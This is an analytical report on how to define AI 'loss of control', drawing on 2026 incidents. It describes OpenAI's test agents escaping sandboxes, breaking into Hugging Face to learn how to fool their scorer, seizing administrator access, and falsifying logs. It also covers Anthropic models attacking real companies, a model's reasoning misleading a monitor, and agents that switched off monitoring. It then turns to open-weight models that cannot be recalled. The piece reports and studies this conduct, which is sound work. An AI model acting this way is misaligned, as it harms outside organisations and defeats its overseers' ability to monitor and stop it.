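SB 53 counts its 15 days from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time after the incident to report it. Hoefer describes another Anthropic test model, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Under SB 53, a company that took two months to notice an incident and two weeks to report it would be on time.

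The voluntary federal practices could still gain legal force through SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document instead, but if it does, failing to meet that document's standards violates California law. If the office designated a document that used the agencies' definition, a developer that chose to follow it could have to report an agent for breaking its operator's limits before anyone was hurt.

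## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also took over part of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do either. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that some observers called the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Whether they are right depends on whose control they mean, and over which systems.

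Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports dated August 26: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote METR's report after six days at OpenAI's offices.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. To pass, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

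Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

According to METR, the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Starting on July 8, about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's network. By July 13 they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

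Many of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. As OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out any task's flag without breaking into the program. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

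The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. In under 13 hours, the agents went from a foothold in one small part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several groups of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

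On July 19, agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. In one test run, they escaped their sandbox and spread to connected machines. In another, copies of a different unreleased model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind. They used the keys to become administrators of a research cluster, a group of linked computers that supported OpenAI's virtual machines. From there they reached credentials for some of the company's cloud services. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) considers this episode even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face.

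OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's inquiry to June 26 through July 13, so they did not investigate the events of July 19. They also could not run the research model themselves. The public record of July 19 and of how the company responded is therefore OpenAI's own account, which advisers it hired helped to check.

### When OpenAI noticed and what it stopped

OpenAI's reports are the only source for the dates below, except for July 13. Hugging Face also reported that it cut off the agents that day, and METR's analysis supports this.

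| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using a message board. They decide that they need not stop it. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the server that hosts the message board offline and starts closing the routes the agents had used. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the agents off from its systems. |
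| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running. |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family. OpenAI locks down the weights. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. |
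| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version from the same family in use and shuts it down. |

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack, after reporting it to the police without knowing who was behind it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not discuss OpenAI's role until about July 20, according to Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and others interviewed by Reuters, whose report CTech carried. By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had learned of its role only because other agents had set off an alarm at OpenAI.

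The attack had already slowed before Hugging Face cut the agents off. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including every coordinator that METR identified, stopped running at about the same time. METR could not find out why. A person may have ended those runs, or they may have reached a limit, so the stop can't be credited to anyone's control without more information.

Once OpenAI's staff knew what was happening, they quickly stopped the active test runs. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. OpenAI describes no attempt by an agent to resist the shutdown.

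OpenAI took longer to find every copy. The July 23 report was wrong, because another version from the same family was still in use six days later. OpenAI says this version had little traffic, and the company does not link it to any misbehavior. Still, a company has to know where every copy of a model is to stop them all, and OpenAI's staff did not know this for those six days.

Their earlier attempt to correct the problem had also failed. The cleanup of July 5 and 6 erased the message board, but by July 8 agents had built a new one and were back on the internet. OpenAI had launched these agents after the cleanup, so it had not failed to switch anything off, but they shared the tendencies of the old ones. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board, and the company found that training had reinforced some of the prying into forbidden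 systems.

### What Altman's admission can mean

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the escape a security incident and said the company was not looking for excuses. One German report was headlined *Altman räumt zeitweisen Kontrollverlust bei KI ein* (2026), or "Altman admits temporary loss of control of AI". "AI" is much too broad a term for what OpenAI lost control of.

In this case, one developer, OpenAI, lost control of about 1,200 running copies of its models, plus the ones that broke into its network on July 19, out of tens of thousands that it had launched. It could not keep those copies to their tasks or inside their sandboxes. This lasted from July 8 until about July 20, or from late May with interruptions if one includes the agents that reached the internet during training.

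It is fair to say that OpenAI lost control of some of its agents for a time, but misleading to say that it couldn't stop them. It could have ended the runs on any of those days if it had known that it needed to. A driver who falls asleep has likewise lost control of the car even though the brakes work. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, control failed because the controller didn't know what the system was doing and so gave no command.

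The admission doesn't support any of three larger claims.

As far as OpenAI's account shows, it kept control of the model's weights. The agents took credentials, code and data, but OpenAI lists no theft of weights. It later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. If an agent had copied the weights to a rented server and run them there, ending the test would not have stopped that copy.

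OpenAI did not lose control of every running copy of GPT-5.6 Sol. While some copies were attacking Hugging Face, customers were using others with the normal safeguards on, and OpenAI reported no effect on its products. Fortune (2026) pointed out the day after the disclosure that OpenAI could still identify the model and control access to it. A model that nobody could find or switch off would be a different and harder problem.

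Nothing that happened on OpenAI's computers in July took any other developer's models out of that developer's control. The claim that "we lost control of AI" would need separate evidence about each of the other developers.

The events of July 19 came closest to a more serious loss of control. The agents involved had administrator access to machines that OpenAI relied on to run and confine agents, and they could issue themselves new administrator credentials. They might have been able to lock OpenAI's staff out of the cluster, and OpenAI would then have lost control of everything on it. But the cluster ran on a commercial cloud service, so the cloud company could probably still have cut the machines off.

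### Whether Hugging Face lost control

Hugging Face also lost control, in its case over its servers. For about two and a half days, OpenAI's agents could run commands on them, read private data and, in places, act as an administrator. The loss would have been the same if the intruders had been human. Hugging Face did not lose control of an AI system, because it never had the power to direct or retrain OpenAI's agents and could only lock them out.

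During the attack, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but didn't know about the break-in. Hugging Face detected the break-in but couldn't switch the agents off and didn't know whom to contact. Someone writing a forecasting question about whether "anyone" could have stopped the agents has to decide whether to count two companies that could have done so together but had not yet spoken. If they count, somebody could have stopped the agents throughout. If the question requires one organization that both knew about the break-in and could shut the agents down, there was none until July 19, although Hugging Face could protect its own systems.

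### Applying the definitions

The table uses the definitions and questions from the earlier sections. It assumes that the models were trained with enough computation for SB 53 to cover them. Apollo's degrees of loss of control come from Stix and colleagues.

| Definition or question | Does July 2026 count? | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | No | "Outside of anyone's control" |
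| EU Code of Practice | Yes, read literally | "Reliably direct" |
| SB 53: weights | No | "Death or bodily injury" |
| SB 53: catastrophe | No | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| SB 53: loss of control | No | "Causing death or bodily injury" |
| SB 53: deception | Unclear | Deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring |
| Apollo: deviation | Yes | Damage below about $1.4 billion |
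| Apollo: bounded loss of control | No | Damage above about $1.4 billion |
| Apollo: strict loss of control | No | Existential catastrophe |
| Manifold: $1 billion in losses | No | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million |
| Manifold: rogue AI | No | One million deaths |
| Power-seeking system shut down | Yes | Developers try to disable a system after it hacks or evades limits |

The incident meets the EU Code's definition of loss of control only if OpenAI's staff count as the "humans" in that definition. Stix and colleagues' narrower reading would probably exclude the incident, because it had little impact on the European market.

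The deception clause is the hardest to apply. The agents extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests. The agents were almost always trying to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely trying to deceive people. California could argue that a scorer is part of how a developer monitors its models, and OpenAI could answer that a scorer only grades their work. Even if California won that argument, it would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would be little help to OpenAI, because ExploitGym is designed to test hacking.

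The question about power-seeking systems resolves yes because OpenAI successfully shut the system down. This holds whether "system" means a running copy or a model, since OpenAI ended the test runs and then deactivated the research model itself. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model.

If the agents had done the same damage but nobody had been able to stop them, only the Safety Report's answer would change, and the other seven would still be no. The two kinds of conduct that alarmed people most, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and an evasion of the developer's control, both seem to have occurred as SB 53 describes them, but there were too few victims to meet the law's threshold. The federal agencies' definition of a "control incident", published three months later, fits the July events much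 better because it doesn't depend on harm.

### Who is responsible

Some critics object to words such as "rogue" and "autonomous". In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that such language directs attention to the model and away from the managers who decided how to build and test it. They warn that investigators who adopt it risk making the company's defense for it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*).

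Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a different objection in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). He denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward was speaking the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, and METR's later findings count against him. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into test programs, not into another company. Many of them recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the other agents. Woodward is right that they showed no sign of malice or rebellion, which the word "rogue" can suggest.

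The point about managers is stronger, and OpenAI's own chronology supports it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In June, responders traced suspicious activity to the test and let the test continue. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had gained administrator access to one of its servers. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI, but somebody in the company did. "Lost control" is the wrong description of June 27 in particular, because the staff could have stopped the run and chose not to.

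Even if all this makes OpenAI responsible, it doesn't show that the company still had control in the second week of July. A company can be responsible for an accident because of what it knew and decided beforehand, even if it could no longer prevent the accident when it happened. A driver who falls asleep is to blame for the crash, especially after nodding off twice that week, but wasn't steering at the time. If a company lost control because it ignored warnings, that is a further reason to hold it responsible.

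The critics could reply that juries and journalists may not distinguish between the two, and that "the agents escaped" sounds more like a natural disaster than the result of a management decision. That is a good reason to name the controller every time. "OpenAI lost control of agents that it was testing with reduced safeguards" is hard to mistake for an excuse. AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes legal responsibility for AI that acts on its own as a question that is still untested.

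### California's lawsuit

The first test may come in California, where the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

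The state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Neither law requires a court to define loss of control. Bonta wants orders forcing OpenAI to change its practices, a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and the surrender of any profits from those practices.

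According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". The count is hard to interpret without a definition of "incident", because one agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and 700 agents that attacked a company for days could each count as one. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman had said in early October that OpenAI would disclose more cases of models acting without permission, but none as severe as those already public.

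Bonta also cites a later disclosure, described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If so, better alarms alone may not prevent a repeat of July, when OpenAI's response depended on an alert.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since July. He also said the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument could help either side, because if every lab has the problem, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it would also have had more reason to expect the attack.

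## Incidents at several companies, and what it would mean for all to lose control

OpenAI's spokesperson was at least partly right that other companies have the same problem. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that models under test had acted on real outside computer systems without permission. These incidents do not support the much larger claim that the industry has lost control of its models.

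### Anthropic's four break-ins

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

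All four happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs it attacked the real one, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. In all four it eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
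- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package in less than an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.
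- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abort its task.

In each case the controller was Anthropic, and the system was a single running copy working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. There were seven such runs. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened, because neither company knew that the exercises were connected to the internet. As with OpenAI, people could have shut the system down but didn't know they needed to. Anthropic found the January case about seven months late. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began its search, and found no sign that any of the models had tried to evade oversight.

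### Bad instructions or loss of control

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. On this view, the models attacked the wrong systems because of how Anthropic had instructed them. It had told them to attack, had not told them which systems were off limits, and had wrongly told them that everything they could reach was simulated.

By September the company had changed its mind. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, deciding that their environment was staged despite signs that it was real.

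The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often after researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. The internal research model usually carried on when researchers reran its case, so it may have stopped in the real incident by luck.

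The Opus 4.7 case therefore looks more like the result of bad instructions, while the Mythos 5 case looks more like a loss of control. A developer that relies on a model to notice a mistake and stop has little control over a model that explains the mistake away.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews records of models' actions. When researchers ran the monitor on the incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Newer Anthropic monitors caught the behavior.

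### Other cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's test model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, and that Anthropic told the government the activity had ceased. Most of the applications came after Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests, so stopping the tests didn't keep its models off real websites.

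Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the form-filling with three other behaviors: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. The company considers all of these much less severe than the four break-ins. Anthropic had lost some control over what its agents did online, but filing a public form is much less serious than breaking into a database.

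In another case, the operator and the developer were different organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. As the operator, the institute was better placed than Anthropic to notice and intervene.

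Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to an error by Meta's testing partner. In September, Google confirmed that its AI had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express put the number at three. In both cases, the control at issue was the developer's control over its own models during testing.

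### "Any" and "all"

With OpenAI's agents included, the incidents support the first two of these claims but not the last two.

| Claim | Supported by the 2026 incidents? |
|---|---|
| At least one company lost control of at least one running copy of a model. | Yes |
| Several companies each lost control of at least one running copy. | Yes |
| At least one company became unable to stop any copy of one of its models. | No |
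| Every leading company became unable to stop any of its models. | No |

"The industry has lost control of its models" sounds like the last claim, but people who say it after reading about the incidents usually have evidence only for the second.

The difference between "any company" and "all companies" matters just as much in forecasts. Suppose there are five leading companies, and each has a 4% chance of losing control of its models in a given year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one company's failure makes another's no more or less likely, then

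P(at least one fails) = 1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5%

P(all five fail) = 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.00001%, or about one in ten million.

If instead the companies always fail together, both probabilities are 4%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that a shared cause makes all five fail, and that the rest of each company's 4% risk is independent.

| How the failures are related | At least one company fails | All five fail |
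|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18.5% | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1% chance of a shared cause, otherwise independent | 15.1% | 1% |
| Always together | 4% | 4% |

The small shared risk barely changes the first probability but makes the second about 100,000 times higher. The probability that all companies lose control therefore depends almost entirely on shared causes. Someone could study each company's safety record in detail and still be unable to estimate it.

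Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance that "AI companies" will lose control of their models next year. This could mean that at least one of the five companies will, or that all five will. If the failures are independent and equally likely, each company's own risk is about 0.8% under the first reading and about 53% under the second. The same forecast could therefore imply that a typical company is fairly safe or that it is more likely than not to lose control.

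A claim that all companies lose control also needs to specify a time. Five companies could each lose control for one week in a different month, so that all of them lose control within the year but at least four are in control at any moment. A forecast about an industry-wide crisis should specify that the failures overlap.

### Common causes

Four companies had incidents in 2026. If five companies each had an independent 4% chance of such an incident in a given year, the chance of four or more having one would be about 1 in 80,000. So either incidents of this fairly mild kind were much more likely than 4% at each company, or they had common causes, and probably both are true.

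The incidents appear clustered partly because of when people looked for them. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the cases it found had happened over several months. Several announcements in one summer don't show that the models all began to misbehave at once.

**Faulty isolation.** Anthropic's four break-ins all involved exercises by the same partner, Irregular, and an internet connection that should not have been there. Meta also blamed its evaluation partner, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). That partner appears to have been Irregular too. If so, the five cases are closer to one piece of evidence than five about how often isolation fails, but they still provide separate evidence about how different models behave once it has failed.

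But faulty isolation can't explain every incident. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes, and the UK institute had connected Mythos 5 to the internet on purpose.

**Several incidents involved tasks that the models could not finish.** In at least two of Anthropic's cases, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its fictional target. The visa applications began when a practice form failed to load, and many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Any company could assign a broken task by mistake, since test designers don't always know that a task is broken.

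AI companies train models in similar ways, by rewarding them for success at tasks, and models sometimes learn to get the reward by cheating. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran nine of its models in it. Eight were ordinary models and never attacked. The ninth, which researchers had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat, attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that a common flaw in training can lead to such an attack, though the researchers made the hacking easy and all nine models came from one company.

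Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior, but it did find a decision it now regrets. It had trained one version of the model partly on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another version without those tasks. It released the second, which its employees found much more usable. Every company wants its models to be useful and persistent, so competitors could independently make the same trade-off.

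These causes can produce similar incidents at several companies in one year. It is harder to see how they could leave every company unable to stop its models. A testing firm's mistake can put a model on the internet, but it can't lock a developer out of its own data centers. For every company to lose control, a shared cause would have to affect the means of stopping models. For example, the software that all the companies use to run their computers could have a flaw, or models at every company could learn to disable monitoring. OpenAI's October disclosure that some of its agents could switch off monitoring is more relevant to that risk than another break-in during a test would be.

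Common causes also make some risks easier to reduce. If two companies rely on the same testing firm, then one repair protects both.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, seems to describe something worse than these incidents. It reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that rapid advances had made the models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

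The report makes two claims about unreleased models at two companies, not about AI companies in general or the models the public uses. The first is that the companies can't safely release these models. This could be true even if they controlled them perfectly, because criminals could misuse a model that follows instructions. The second is that the companies struggle to control the models even in their own tests. Only the second is directly about loss of control, and "difficult, if not impossible" could mean anything from a model that sometimes leaves its sandbox to one that staff can't shut down.

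Anonymous testimony is good evidence that the debate exists. Employees risk their jobs by talking to reporters, and two dozen of them are unlikely to have invented the same argument. It is much weaker evidence of how many employees agree, because the sources were not a random sample and worried people have more reason to talk. Their accounts are also not independent observations of a model, since colleagues read the same internal reports and hear the same stories. If one influential test was wrong, many of the accounts could be wrong too.

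According to Mills, researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story to satisfy monitors. Anthropic's published finding that Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor makes this more plausible, though the reasoning may have been biased rather than deliberately deceptive. None of this shows that either company has tried to shut down a model and failed.

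OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that the models are hard to control or said whether it could stop every copy.

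Anthropic is right that a company may be unable to control a model even if it decides not to release it. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Keeping a model internal still limits how many people can misuse it and makes its copies easier to track, provided nobody steals the weights.

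## Open-weight models, whose copies no developer can recall

Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model and run it without asking the company, and the company can no longer track or stop the copies. It gives up this control deliberately, without any theft, escape or software failure.

### What a developer gives up

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, block a customer, replace the model or switch it off.

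In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a new version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, with an earlier one because outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

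OpenAI cannot recall copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Nobody has a reliable way to stop them from using and sharing the copies they already have.

| What the developer wants to do | If it hosts the model | If it has published the weights |
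|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | It can review requests. | It sees only what users report or make public. |
| Cut off a user | It closes the account. | It can't, though it may be able to sue over a breach of the license. |
| Keep safeguards on | It runs filters on its own machines. | Users can switch off the filters and retrain the model. |
| Fix a fault | It replaces the model for everyone. | It publishes a new version, which users may ignore. |
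| Shut the model down | It stops every copy. | It stops its own copies and asks websites to remove the file. |

Bengio and colleagues describe removing the model file from websites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined user can still get a copy from someone who saved it.

A developer therefore has to use most of its control before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before publishing the weights. It isn't clear how much this helps. Casper and colleagues found that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and that it may work less well for hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Users can also undo the safeguards on any model with enough retraining,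 as Casper and colleagues point out, so a developer can only hope to make this slow and expensive.

Moonshot also had a short period in which it could still have altered or withdrawn Kimi K3.1 Pro, before it published the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face.

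### One copy, one model and a class of models

After a release, somebody still controls each copy. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, which gives the hospital more control than it would have over a rented model. But the hospital can't control the copies that other organizations run.

Before a model's weights are released, the developer can stop every copy. After an ordinary release, someone can still stop each copy, but no single person or organization can stop them all.

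The operators could stop every copy if they all acted together, but nobody has a list of them, and some would refuse. Suppose there are 10,000 operators, the developer reaches all of them, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of deleting its copy when asked. On average, 9,990 operators delete their copies. The chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and a single remaining copy is enough to make more. A developer with willing users may be able to stop nearly all use of a model and still have almost no chance of eliminating it. Stopping 99.9% of the copies would nearly solve the problem of a model that gives bad medical advice, but it might not help much with a model that can design a pandemic virus.

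Control over open-weight models as a class differs from control over a single model. If every operator deleted Kimi K3.1 Pro, many could switch to another open-weight model the same day, so a government worried about what such models can do would have gained little. Developers still control what joins the class, because they can decide not to publish their next model even though they can't recall earlier ones.

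Operators can also lose control of open-weight models. According to Matias and Zhang, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines can power a self-spreading program. Whoever launches such a program may be unable to stop it, and the owners of the machines it reaches can stop it only if they know it is there. In that case, people can no longer safely assume, as they usually do, that every copy has an operator in charge.

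### Whether an ordinary release counts

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, 10,000 organizations download them, and every copy does what its operator asks. Whether this is a loss of control under the EU Code depends on how "humans" and "a model" are read in the Code's definition.

| | "A model" means each copy separately | "A model" means all the copies together |
|---|---|---|
| **"Humans" means the developer** | Lost for every copy that others run | Lost |
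| **"Humans" means the operators** | Not lost | Lost, unless the operators can all act together |

If "humans" means the developer, control was lost as soon as other people had the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) similarly says that after a release or a leak, the developer will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others build with the weights. If it is enough for operators to have control, then control has not been lost, and more people can modify the model than before.

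"Losing" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include giving up control deliberately, as a company does when it publishes a model's weights. Few people would say that someone who sells a car has lost control of it. But the consequences for everyone else may be the same as if a thief had published the weights, which is a good reason not to judge whether control was lost by the developer's intentions alone.

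The International AI Safety Report's definition is easier to apply. An ordinary release doesn't meet it, because each copy is still under someone's control. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a release either, since nobody has been hurt. If a downloaded copy later injured someone, the developer might never find out, even if the law covered the model. Matias and Zhang give this as a reason to extend the duty to report beyond developers.

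A drafter who wants to count thefts and escapes as loss of control, but not open releases, could write that "the developer can no longer shut down every copy of the model, apart from copies that it chose to release". That condition alone would always exempt open-weight models, even a model that escapes from the hospital running it. The definition therefore also needs a condition such as "or the operator of a copy can no longer shut that copy down". A drafter who wants publication itself to count should say so.

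### How capable and how common these models are

These distinctions matter more because open-weight models are not much weaker than models whose weights companies keep private. Willison reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

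Amazon (2026) released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1 and published a comparison with others, including Large 4 from the French company Mistral. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE, a coding test | Amazon's private tasks | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
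| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 67.9 |

The best open models beat these two closed ones on DeepSWE but are well behind on the other tests. Amazon considers its private tasks the most objective measure because it keeps them out of training. So the gap between open and closed models is larger than the index suggests, although Ergo still beat GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation, on those tasks.

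A joint report published on November 20, 2026, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

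Airbnb runs customized versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common the models are.

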